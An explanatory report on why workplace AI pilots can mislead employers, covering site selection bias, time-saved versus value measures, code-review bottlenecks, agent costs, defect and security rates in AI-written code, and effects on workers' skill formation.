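A manager who picks which offices or companies go first makes the same kind of selection on a larger scale. Detecting its effect requires many trials of nearly the same product, and AI tools change too quickly for that. Energy companies have such trials. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomised trials, covering 8.6 million American households, of letters from the company Opower that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'.

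In randomised trials at the first ten sites, covering half a million households, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. At the next 101 sites, the average was 1.26%. Most buyers would have been satisfied with the evidence from the first ten. Allcott tried to predict the later results from the early ones by adjusting for differences between households, such as electric heating and home size, but the predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, or roughly a third to a half of the true saving.

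The early sites were unusual for several reasons. Energy companies often began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and then extended the letters to other customers. Areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents were more likely to join, and those residents responded more strongly. Investor-owned companies mostly waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and then got smaller savings. Only the choice of heavy users was a deliberate attempt to start where the effect would be largest. According to Opower's president, the company and its first clients had little idea where the letters would work best.

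An employer that starts with the department whose manager volunteered could unintentionally repeat this pattern. That department may have well-organised files, tasks that suit AI and staff who like new software. But results from early sites can also understate the benefit. Allcott points out that innovative organisations may already have programmes that do part of the same job, which leaves less for a new one to add. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their code editors for years before the new agents arrived. A firm with no AI tools might therefore gain more from an agent than they did, if its staff could learn to use it equally well.

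Choosing strong sites can hide harm as well as exaggerate benefits. Allcott describes two large 1990s trials of surgery on a hardened artery in the neck, which accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the surgery nearly doubled. Other researchers later found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs. An AI pilot among a firm's best analysts can hide harm in a similar way, because they are the people most likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

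The most direct remedy is to choose pilot sites at random from all the places that might eventually get the tool. In Allcott's data, the average from the early sites was still misleading after dozens of trials, while even a fairly small random sample would have predicted the overall result better. A firm with forty offices could pick eight at random, perhaps four large and four small, and put more effort into persuading any reluctant ones among them to take part than into finding volunteers.

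If the firm can only test the tool in willing offices, it should still use a control group there. Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself, even though the other sites were unrepresentative.

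## From time saved to work delivered

Even a pilot with the right participants and a proper control group could mislead an employer, because most pilots measure how quickly people do tasks, while the employer pays for finished work that somebody needs.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

AI speeds up some tasks more than others, so people who get it tend to divide their day differently. In a note on this effect, which it calls task substitution, METR distinguishes three measures of the gain. The gain on old tasks compares how long a person's pre-AI workload takes with and without AI. The gain on new tasks makes the same comparison for the workload the person chooses once AI is available. The third measure is the value gain, which METR expects to lie between the other two:

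gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

In METR's example, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still divides the day equally and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

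The old workload would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The new workload takes eight hours and would have taken twelve without AI, a gain of 50%. To put a number on value, METR supposes that the engineer needs both kinds of output:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

This rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a gain of 41%.

The three measures differ more as AI gets better at one of the tasks. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour with or without AI.

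| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Gain in value | 41% | 124% |
| Gain on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

In the second case, a vendor and a sceptic could both time the work correctly, yet the vendor could report that AI had tripled the engineer's speed while the sceptic reported a gain of two-thirds.

METR borrows the ordering from the economics of the cost of living. When strawberries get cheaper, calculating the savings from last month's shopping basket understates the benefit to a shopper, who can now buy more of them. Using this month's basket overstates the benefit, because the shopper would not have bought so many at the old price.

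The ordering assumes that people divide their time to produce the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. The second assumption looks doubtful after METR's early-2025 trial. Someone who moves hours to a task that AI actually slows down could produce less than before. METR also notes that people may spend time on a tool now to be faster later, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. It accepts that such complications could reverse the order.

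### Estimates from records of AI use

Records of what people did with AI mostly show the gain on new tasks, because they contain only work that somebody chose to give to AI. METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the staff members.

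METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain. It compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates and found that they usually agreed to within a factor of two or three, but the model's were mostly longer. The measured time may also be too short, because a ten-minute window in which someone silently reads the agent's code counts as zero.

The larger problem is that some of the work would not have been done without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member and found that such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours. METR calls these jobs "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. A handsome chart for an internal meeting, for example, might have taken a day to make by hand but be worth less than a day's work.

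Even an accurate ratio covers only part of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall speedup on new tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher had also divided the day equally before AI, that old eight-hour workload would now take five hours, a speedup of only 1.6 times.

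The method does capture gains from parallel work, which timed trials can miss. The person with the highest ratio kept an average of more than two main agents running at once, while METR's trials gave developers one task at a time. Such a trial would understate the gain for anyone who runs several agents at once, though the extra tasks may again be the less valuable ones.

Tamkin and McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, used similar records in 2025 to estimate the effect on the whole economy. According to METR, they estimated that the Claude chatbot cut task time by 80% and that people regularly used it for tasks accounting for about 11% of work, weighted by wages. Together, these figures implied a productivity rise of roughly 17%.

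METR thinks the 11% figure probably overstates the gain in value, even though it comes from a standard list of occupational tasks that predates AI and so might be expected to understate it. The reason is that each entry on the list covers many different pieces of work. Preparing memos and reports, for example, includes some that Claude can draft from supplied material and others that depend on knowing the people involved. Workers bring Claude the first kind, so an 80% saving on those is little evidence of the saving on the others. If people simply do more of the easy ones, the gain in value can be very small even when the saving on each is huge.

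Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied the method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long one engineer without AI would need for each merged pull request. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken one engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.

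The starting figure represents two of 101 days, but the share was also about 1% in the second half of 2025, so the increase is probably real. Its size is harder to trust, because the highest of the three models' estimates for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. The analysis also assigned hours only to days on which contributors recorded code changes, so three days of work recorded on one day would look like one superhuman day. Epoch AI describes its results as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or worked differently.

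### A faster step in a longer process

Suppose that every saved hour goes into useful work. The organisation may still deliver little more, because writing is only one step. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35% of software development, with the rest going on review, working out requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If coding takes 30% of delivery time and AI doubles its speed, the time that remains is:

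0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.85

Delivery takes 15% less time. If the AI wrote code instantly, it would take 30% less.

This assumes that AI doesn't change how long the other steps take. If review normally takes 20% of delivery time, and takes 50% longer because there is more code to read, the overall saving falls from 15% to 5%.

Work can also pile up in front of a step that has no spare capacity. For example, a team might submit 40 pull requests a week and have reviewers who can check 44. If an AI assistant raises submissions to 50, the team completes 44, or 10% more than before, and six join the queue every week. After a twelve-week pilot, 72 are waiting, which is more than a week and a half of reviewing. If the pilot's measure is submissions, the result is a 25% gain. An even better coding tool would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of pull requests completed.

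O'Reilly, a technology publisher, reports signs of this in practice. In data from 28 million automated build-and-test runs on the service CircleCI, activity was heavy on developers' separate copies of their programs but flat or falling on the main versions. O'Reilly also quotes an engineering director at Anthropic who said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team any more, but verification, code review and security now did.

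### More code and slower reviews

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares whole firms and provides the best evidence on whether extra code becomes finished work. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software companies use to track their engineers' work. The August version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, calendar entries and tickets in Jira, a task-management program. A ticket counts as resolved once the work is in use.

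Firms adopted AI tools at different times. Chen and Stratton compared how output changed at firms that had adopted them with how it changed at firms that had not yet adopted them or never did. This staggered difference-in-differences design works only if output would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because the time a firm takes to get a tool through security checks, legal approval and small pilots has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. That is plausible, but a firm might also hurry a purchase through because it has a big project coming.

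| Change after the firm adopted | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
| Resolved Jira tickets | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; above 12% ruled out |

Developers wrote much more code with agents, but the firms did not resolve significantly more tickets or complete significantly more large projects. Each ticket might have come to cover more work, in which case the ticket count would hide a gain. Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each ticket should take an engineer, and found no change in the average. But reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

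A result that rules out gains above 12% is still consistent with a gain of 8%, which many firms would pay for. The estimates also average over everyone at firms that adopted the tool, including people who never opened it, so they are smaller than the effect on keen users.

Chen and Stratton updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that the new version covers 655 firms and estimates that agents increase code by 44%, pull requests by 36% and resolved tickets by 13.7%. The ticket estimate is of borderline significance, but it is above the August version's maximum of 12%, which should no longer be quoted as current. Resolved tickets still grew only about a third as much as code did.

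The update also reports that the time from submitting a pull request to getting it approved rose by 56%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 23%, while labour spent on review rose by 43%. Hiring more reviewers may not help much in the short run, because people already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews. Nearly four-fifths of the firms had AI review tools, but humans still did most of the reviewing.

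Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review keeps improving at its present pace, software output in their model rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. Such long projections depend heavily on the model, but the gap between them suggests how much of the future gain from faster coding could be lost at review.

### From code to releases

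A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), finds the same narrowing among developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. It followed more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete (2022), agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

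Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They avoided comparisons within the same year because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately. The table gives the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
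| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's best-known figures are larger because they add together the effects of all three generations of tools. The combined effect is a 180% increase in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. These totals combine effects on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so they do not describe any one group's experience.

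These percentages would also mislead a firm that employs full-time developers. Each developer counts equally, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two adds as much to the average as someone who goes from 50 to 100. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits and the most active quarter made 62% more. The most active quarter averaged about 20 commits a week beforehand and is probably more like a company's engineering staff.

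People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a software-packaging tool that contains no AI, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits after the initial excitement. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, so 23% is likely the most that busy periods added, which is a small part of a 109% rise.

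Demirer and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review and design. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the stage produces this many times as much as before:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

θ measures how strongly the stage depends on what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra input can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Doubling the amount of code then raises output by 43% at the next stage and 25% at the one after. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%, because at such a low σ code is a poor substitute for the people who have to handle it.

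This deliberately simple model uses the same two values at every stage and leaves out the possibility that people shift their effort to stages where work is piling up. It also underestimates the effect of agents, which increased files, commits and pull requests by much more than their effect on code alone would imply. Agents evidently help at some of the later stages too, so the narrowing should weaken as AI takes on more of them.

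Releasing more software does not necessarily lead to more use. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on the App Store, Google Play or the Chrome Web Store. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or users have not found them yet. Their data also leave out the internal software that most companies would be piloting AI to write.

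### Colleagues without the tool

In an office, colleagues of the tool's users often handle the extra output. Interference is the tool's effect on people who were not given it, such as the supervisors who spent four more minutes checking each assisted briefing note. Interference can make a tool look better than it is, because the extra work slows down the pilot's comparison group.

Suppose half of a twenty-person team gets an AI assistant. Each person completed ten pull requests a week before. The ten users now complete twelve each, and the other ten, who take on the extra reviewing, complete nine each.

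| | Before | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Ten users | 100 | 120 |
| Ten non-users | 100 | 90 |
| Whole team | 200 | 210 |

Users produce 33% more than non-users, but the team's total output rises only 5%. Choosing the users by lottery would not remove this discrepancy, because a lottery makes the groups alike only at the start, and the tool then affects both. The users' own 20% gain would not hold in a full rollout either, because there would be no colleagues without the tool left to do the extra reviewing.

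Interference can also hide a benefit. If the users spent their saved time reviewing, their colleagues could write more, and the gap between the groups would shrink even as the team improved.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to study 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, total pull requests had more than tripled while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

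The company coped mainly by shifting review to software. The share of pull requests reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to 21%. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, by contrast, human review became slower and more demanding. Neither change in review would show up in the count of merged pull requests, which was the company's measure of success.

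He et al. estimated the effect of AI by comparing developers who adopted it with colleagues in the same month. This removes outside influences such as holidays, but it also removes any slowdown that hit everyone at once, including longer waits for review. Chen and Stratton's comparison captures such slowdowns because they compared whole firms, and a delay anywhere inside a firm lowers its output.

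### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

Much of the gain from a faster task can be lost before the product is finished, so many pilots may well fail to improve a company's results. The most quoted failure rate, 95%, comes from a 2025 report by NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

According to Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues*, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly known company AI projects, surveyed 350 employees and spoke to 150 industry leaders. They found that about 5% of pilots brought significant revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on revenue. The article's headline limits the 95% failure rate to revenue, but a later heading omits that qualification and describes 95% of generative AI pilots as failing.

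A pilot could succeed without measurably changing the company's revenue. If 200 of a company's 10,000 employees become 10% more productive and the company sells everything extra they make, revenue rises by about 0.2%. That increase is too small to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales from one quarter to the next.

Many useful pilots are not meant to raise revenue. Tech.co reports that the researchers found the best returns in back-office work, where AI let companies spend less on outsourcing and outside agencies. Those savings leave revenue unchanged, so some of the best projects would fail a strict revenue test.

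The figure indicates that, in 2025, few of the companies in this sample could point to substantial revenue from their generative AI projects. It does not measure how likely a new pilot is to save time or money, and the evidence Tech.co describes includes no comparison with similar companies that did not run a pilot. The tools have also improved greatly since then.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms had adopted AI but used it shallowly, mainly by buying subscriptions. The researchers think productivity gains probably take time to turn into revenue, which would explain why the gains are hard to find in firms' accounts.

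### Gains that wait for reorganisation

When results disappoint, supporters of workplace AI reasonably argue that the large gains come only after a firm has reorganised its work around the tool. They point out that the computers companies bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only after firms had changed their procedures and staff had learned new skills.

Results from the company with the doubling target seem to support this only in part. Its developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, ten months after the target was announced. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and He and colleagues estimate that adoption and accumulated use had raised output by 46% by the end of the period. The rest of the increase occurred among users and non-users alike, so it may or may not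 be due to AI.

The developers do not appear to have split their work to inflate the number of pull requests, which is easy to inflate when management has made it a target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Measured from the month each developer started, the average gain was 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine. Most of the gain therefore came within the length of an ordinary pilot, so the evidence that it built up slowly is weaker than the ten months suggest. The heaviest users went on to roughly triple their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers have more work to give to an AI, so heavy use may partly be a result of high output.

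Better models could produce the same rise over time as learning or reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The developers' gains shrank and levelled off over several months, then jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or two others, but so few developers were still working without AI that the researchers could easily have missed one. Their method would also miss any improvement that reached everyone in the same month.

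Direct tests of reorganisation are scarce. The study of two Brazilian offices cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the new working method. Atlassian, which makes Jira, describes a team of five that dropped its usual planning meetings and worked mainly through agents. Output per engineer was about five times that on a comparable product built the usual way. But output was mostly measured by the amount and complexity of the code, and agents produce a lot of code. A member of the project also chose the comparison.

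The reply is also hard to disprove, since a firm can always blame a poor result on too little reorganisation. To make it testable, the firm would have to say before the pilot which step it will change and when it expects to deliver more work. For example, a software team might commit to doubling its review capacity by March and expect to complete more features by June.

### What the AI costs

Whether or not a firm reorganises its work, that work has to be worth more than the AI costs, and the cost can grow quickly. An assistant usually has a fixed monthly price, but firms often pay for agents by the amount of text the model reads and writes. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by about 70% over the same period, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold.

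The cost of each *additional* pull request is higher than the average. If AI caused the whole rise from 21 to 44 a month, each extra one cost about $37 in April. If AI raised output by only 46%, it was responsible for about 14 of the 44:

$856 ÷ 14 ≈ $61

That is cheap for fixing a fault that customers complain about, but wasted if nobody needed the pull request. This company set no limit on AI spending, so others may pay less, though OpenAI's heaviest users pay far more.

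If employing a developer costs $15,000 a month, spending $856 on AI adds nearly 6%, and the developer's team must deliver that much more value to break even. If the extra tickets were as valuable as the old ones, the 13.7% rise in resolved tickets in Chen and Stratton's update would comfortably cover the added cost, but a 5% rise would not. This calculation leaves out reviewers' time. If reviewers cost the same to employ, about nine extra hours of reviewing per developer each month would cost as much as the AI.

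A pilot's timing also affects budget forecasts. A three-month pilot at this company starting in July 2025 would have included the month when Claude Code cost $42 per developer, and a manager who based the next year's budget on that month would have been wrong by a factor of twenty.

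## Harms to the quality of work and to workers' skills

Some harms from using an AI agent take longer to appear than its monthly bill, and during a three-month pilot they can look like time saved. A program can become harder to change, a security flaw can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it, and a junior developer who finishes tasks with AI may never learn to do them alone.

### Complicated and duplicated code

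Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that hasty code creates later. If AI lets a team write more code, or more complicated code, than it would have by hand, anyone who later changes the program has more to read and understand.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It identified adopters by a settings file that Cursor users can add to a project. It matched them with 1,380 projects that had no such file but had been similarly active over the previous six months, and compared how the two groups changed. It measured code quality with SonarQube, a program that warns of likely faults and scores how hard code is to follow.

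| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines of code added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this speed gain was gone after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, though much of both came from having more code. After allowing for program size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity.

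The extra complexity probably did not cancel the speed gain by itself. The researchers found that projects add code more slowly as they become more complex, but they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to offset Cursor's benefit. They think many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and used it less. Projects still added code faster in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings file, though those were probably busy months anyway. Teams that stop using a tool still have to maintain the code they wrote with it.

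Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, so a firm with compulsory code review might keep complexity down better. The study doesn't establish that Cursor increased code duplication, though that is a reasonable worry. An assistant may write a new function instead of finding the existing one, and developers then have to fix any fault in every copy.

A more direct test of maintainability is how long other developers take to change the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind, run in late 2024. It began with 76 versions of a small recipe-search website, to which developers had added a feature. About half of these versions had been made with AI. The versions were then randomly assigned to 75 other developers, who had to add another feature without AI.

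The median developer took 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes to extend code written without it. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance, because the interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The finished code scored 8.49 and 8.44 respectively on a ten-point quality scale. The trial therefore found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to work with, but it was large enough to detect only big effects and cannot rule out a slowdown of about a fifth.

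Two features of the trial could hide a problem with the AI-assisted code. People who preferred working with AI wrote nearly all the AI-assisted versions, so the comparison partly reflects differences between developers rather than the effect of the tool. Also, only a third of the 225 developers who were asked to extend the code submitted a working result, so the average leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was a mess.

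The two studies are compatible because Borg and colleagues tested one feature in a small program, whereas the Cursor projects accumulated code for months. One AI-assisted feature is probably not much harder to maintain than any other. Faster growth in complexity is fairly well established for small open-source projects using tools from 2024 and 2025, and plausible for companies. In the trial by Borg and colleagues, developers who inherited AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated function worse (55% against 31%), which could add up over years. They also more often simplified one (20% against 9%).

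### Defects

Most of that evidence predates the widespread use of agents. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied agents' code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They tracked each new line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified the reason for that commit. They also ran automatic scanners for security weaknesses.

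| Outcome | Agents' code compared with human code | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change for any reason | 11% higher | 15% lower to 45% higher |
| Rate of corrective change | 49% higher | 5% to 112% higher |
| Rate of bug fixes | 51% higher | 6% to 116% higher |
| Security weaknesses per line | 14% more | 8% to 21% more |
| Severe security weaknesses per line | 51% more | 33% to 70% more |

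Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines, compared with 2.7% of human lines. Developers changed the agents' code less often for some other reasons, such as formatting, so measuring only total rework would have shown no clear difference.

The gap opened within weeks of the code being merged and then stayed roughly constant. A three-month pilot could detect it if someone records why people change the code and traces each repair to the code that needed it. Humans made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. If the pilot only counts each person's output, those repairs will look like extra productivity by the people who made them.

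Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were 8% higher. Agents' code needed more upkeep relative to human code in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Firms that review less of their code because agents produce so much of it may therefore face more upkeep, although projects that skip reviews may also have other faults that could explain the difference.

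Nobody randomly assigned the work in these projects, so agents may have been given tasks that are more likely to need fixing. Some of the code counted as human was probably written with undisclosed AI help, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

Results from an older dataset are more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from human developers between December 2024 and July 2025. Developers reversed 11.5% of merged human pull requests within 90 days. For agents, the share ranged from 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex to 14.5% for Devin, and the other three were statistically indistinguishable from humans. A pilot of one product may therefore be a poor guide to a rival product, though the rates may also differ because people gave the agents different kinds of work.

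These results conflict with Xia and Miller's less than they seem to. Reversing a whole change is rarer and more drastic than repairing a few lines, and Xia and Miller found no clear difference in reversals either. Agents' code in 2025 and early 2026 probably needed more small repairs, but there is no general sign that it failed outright more often.

Some faults last much longer than a pilot. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used automatic checks to find 484,366 problems that AI tools had introduced in 302,600 commits. Of the problems they could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Almost nine-tenths of all the problems were matters of style or structure that may never cause a failure. But in one project, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, and the error stayed in the program for three weeks until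 a maintainer fixed it. The figures don't show whether AI's mistakes last longer than people's, because they include no comparison with code written by people.

### Security flaws

A security flaw usually causes no harm until an attacker finds it, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the code is secure. Scanning the code reveals some flaws earlier, but studies using scans have reached different conclusions about whether agents write less secure code than people. Xia and Miller found more weaknesses in agents' code than in people's, especially severe ones. Kraishan found a suspicious pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, compared with 4.6% of people's, partly because agents less often wrote passwords directly into the code.

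The methods differ enough to explain some of this. Kraishan searched for eight types of flaw by matching text patterns in code written in three programming languages, and looked at older agents and more popular projects. Xia and Miller used a dedicated scanner and counted weaknesses per line of code. Both methods raise false alarms and miss flaws that depend on how parts of a program interact. Xia and Miller's data are newer, so their result is more relevant to a firm choosing a tool now, but it is an average over many agents and tasks.

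Recent experiments suggest how flaws could accumulate. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy mistakes already in a program. They removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a dangerous memory error, then asked agents to rewrite it. Each agent did every task in two versions of the project, one where similar code elsewhere was mostly safe and one where it was mostly unsafe.

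When the similar code was unsafe, the share of attempts in which agents wrote working code without the error fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also did worse in the unsafe version. Sun and colleagues chose places where copying was both possible and harmful, so the effect on ordinary work should be smaller. In a second experiment, agents built new web services alongside existing ones that they did not need to consult. The share of new services that were correct and secure fell by only 3.4 points when the existing services were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

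Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it. But when the agents were asked to review their own flawed C and C++ code, they identified the flaw about 70% of the time. A separate review by the same agent might therefore catch many of these errors with little extra effort, although it would need to avoid giving developers too many false alarms.

Agents copy flaws from existing code, so a firm that pilots an agent on a clean new project could underestimate the risk in its older software. The problem could compound, because each copied flaw gives the next agent another bad example. The copying is well demonstrated, but nobody has shown how quickly a company's software deteriorates this way.

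### Documents that colleagues have to repair

AI lets someone send a fluent draft with very little thought, which saves the sender time but leaves the reader to find what is missing or wrong. The reader may not find it, since an invented reference looks like a real one. Software records who changed what, but few offices know how long people spend fixing each other's reports.

The best-known evidence of harm to the quality of work is a survey of 1,150 US office workers, reported in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered AI-made work that looks finished but does little to advance a task. About 40% of respondents said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took nearly two hours to deal with.

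The two-hour figure relies on recipients' memory, and they often have to guess whether AI was involved. The survey also has no comparable figure for bad drafts that people write unaided, which were already common before AI. It shows that many workers feel burdened by colleagues' AI output, but not that offices spend more time fixing bad work than they used to.

Measurements of quality usually leave out what happens after the writer finishes. In the Irish central bank's trial, AI users gave worse answers on data tasks and better answers on document tasks, but nobody passed the answers to a colleague and timed the corrections. A pilot could easily do this.

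Firmer evidence comes from the software project curl, whose maintainers check security reports from outsiders. According to *Vibe Coding*, curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, shut down a six-year-old programme that paid for such reports after worthless AI-written ones overwhelmed the maintainers. Stenberg also says that skilled people have used AI to find deep flaws that no earlier tool had found. AI wasted the maintainers' time or saved it, depending on whether the sender had checked the report.

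Errors can also survive several rounds of checking. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors, including references to work that did not exist. An outside academic had spotted them after publication. One case can't establish how common such errors are, but they can surface long after an organization has counted the time it saved on drafting.

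### Skills that people don't learn

Workers learn partly by solving problems they get stuck on, and AI can solve those problems for them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic with 52 developers who had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

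Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that people who used AI for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz, while those who worked without it averaged 67%. Because the study was small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI had encountered more errors and had to fix them.

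Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group at work and sorted 24 of its members by how they used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
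| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, much the same as the group without AI. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged about 33%. The developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been more curious or more knowledgeable to begin with, so the gap doesn't establish that asking for explanations led to higher scores. Encouraging staff to ask AI for explanations may well be good advice all the same.

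Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so it measured what they understood that day, not what they could do a year later. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, which suggests that experienced staff can also learn less with AI when a tool is new to them. People without AI also reported learning more, so workers may judge their own learning better than the time AI saves.

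In interviews reported in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most participants said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write particular pieces of code and asked only about business rules and the project's conventions and design. This saves the seniors time during a pilot but removes one of their chances to notice what a junior does not understand.

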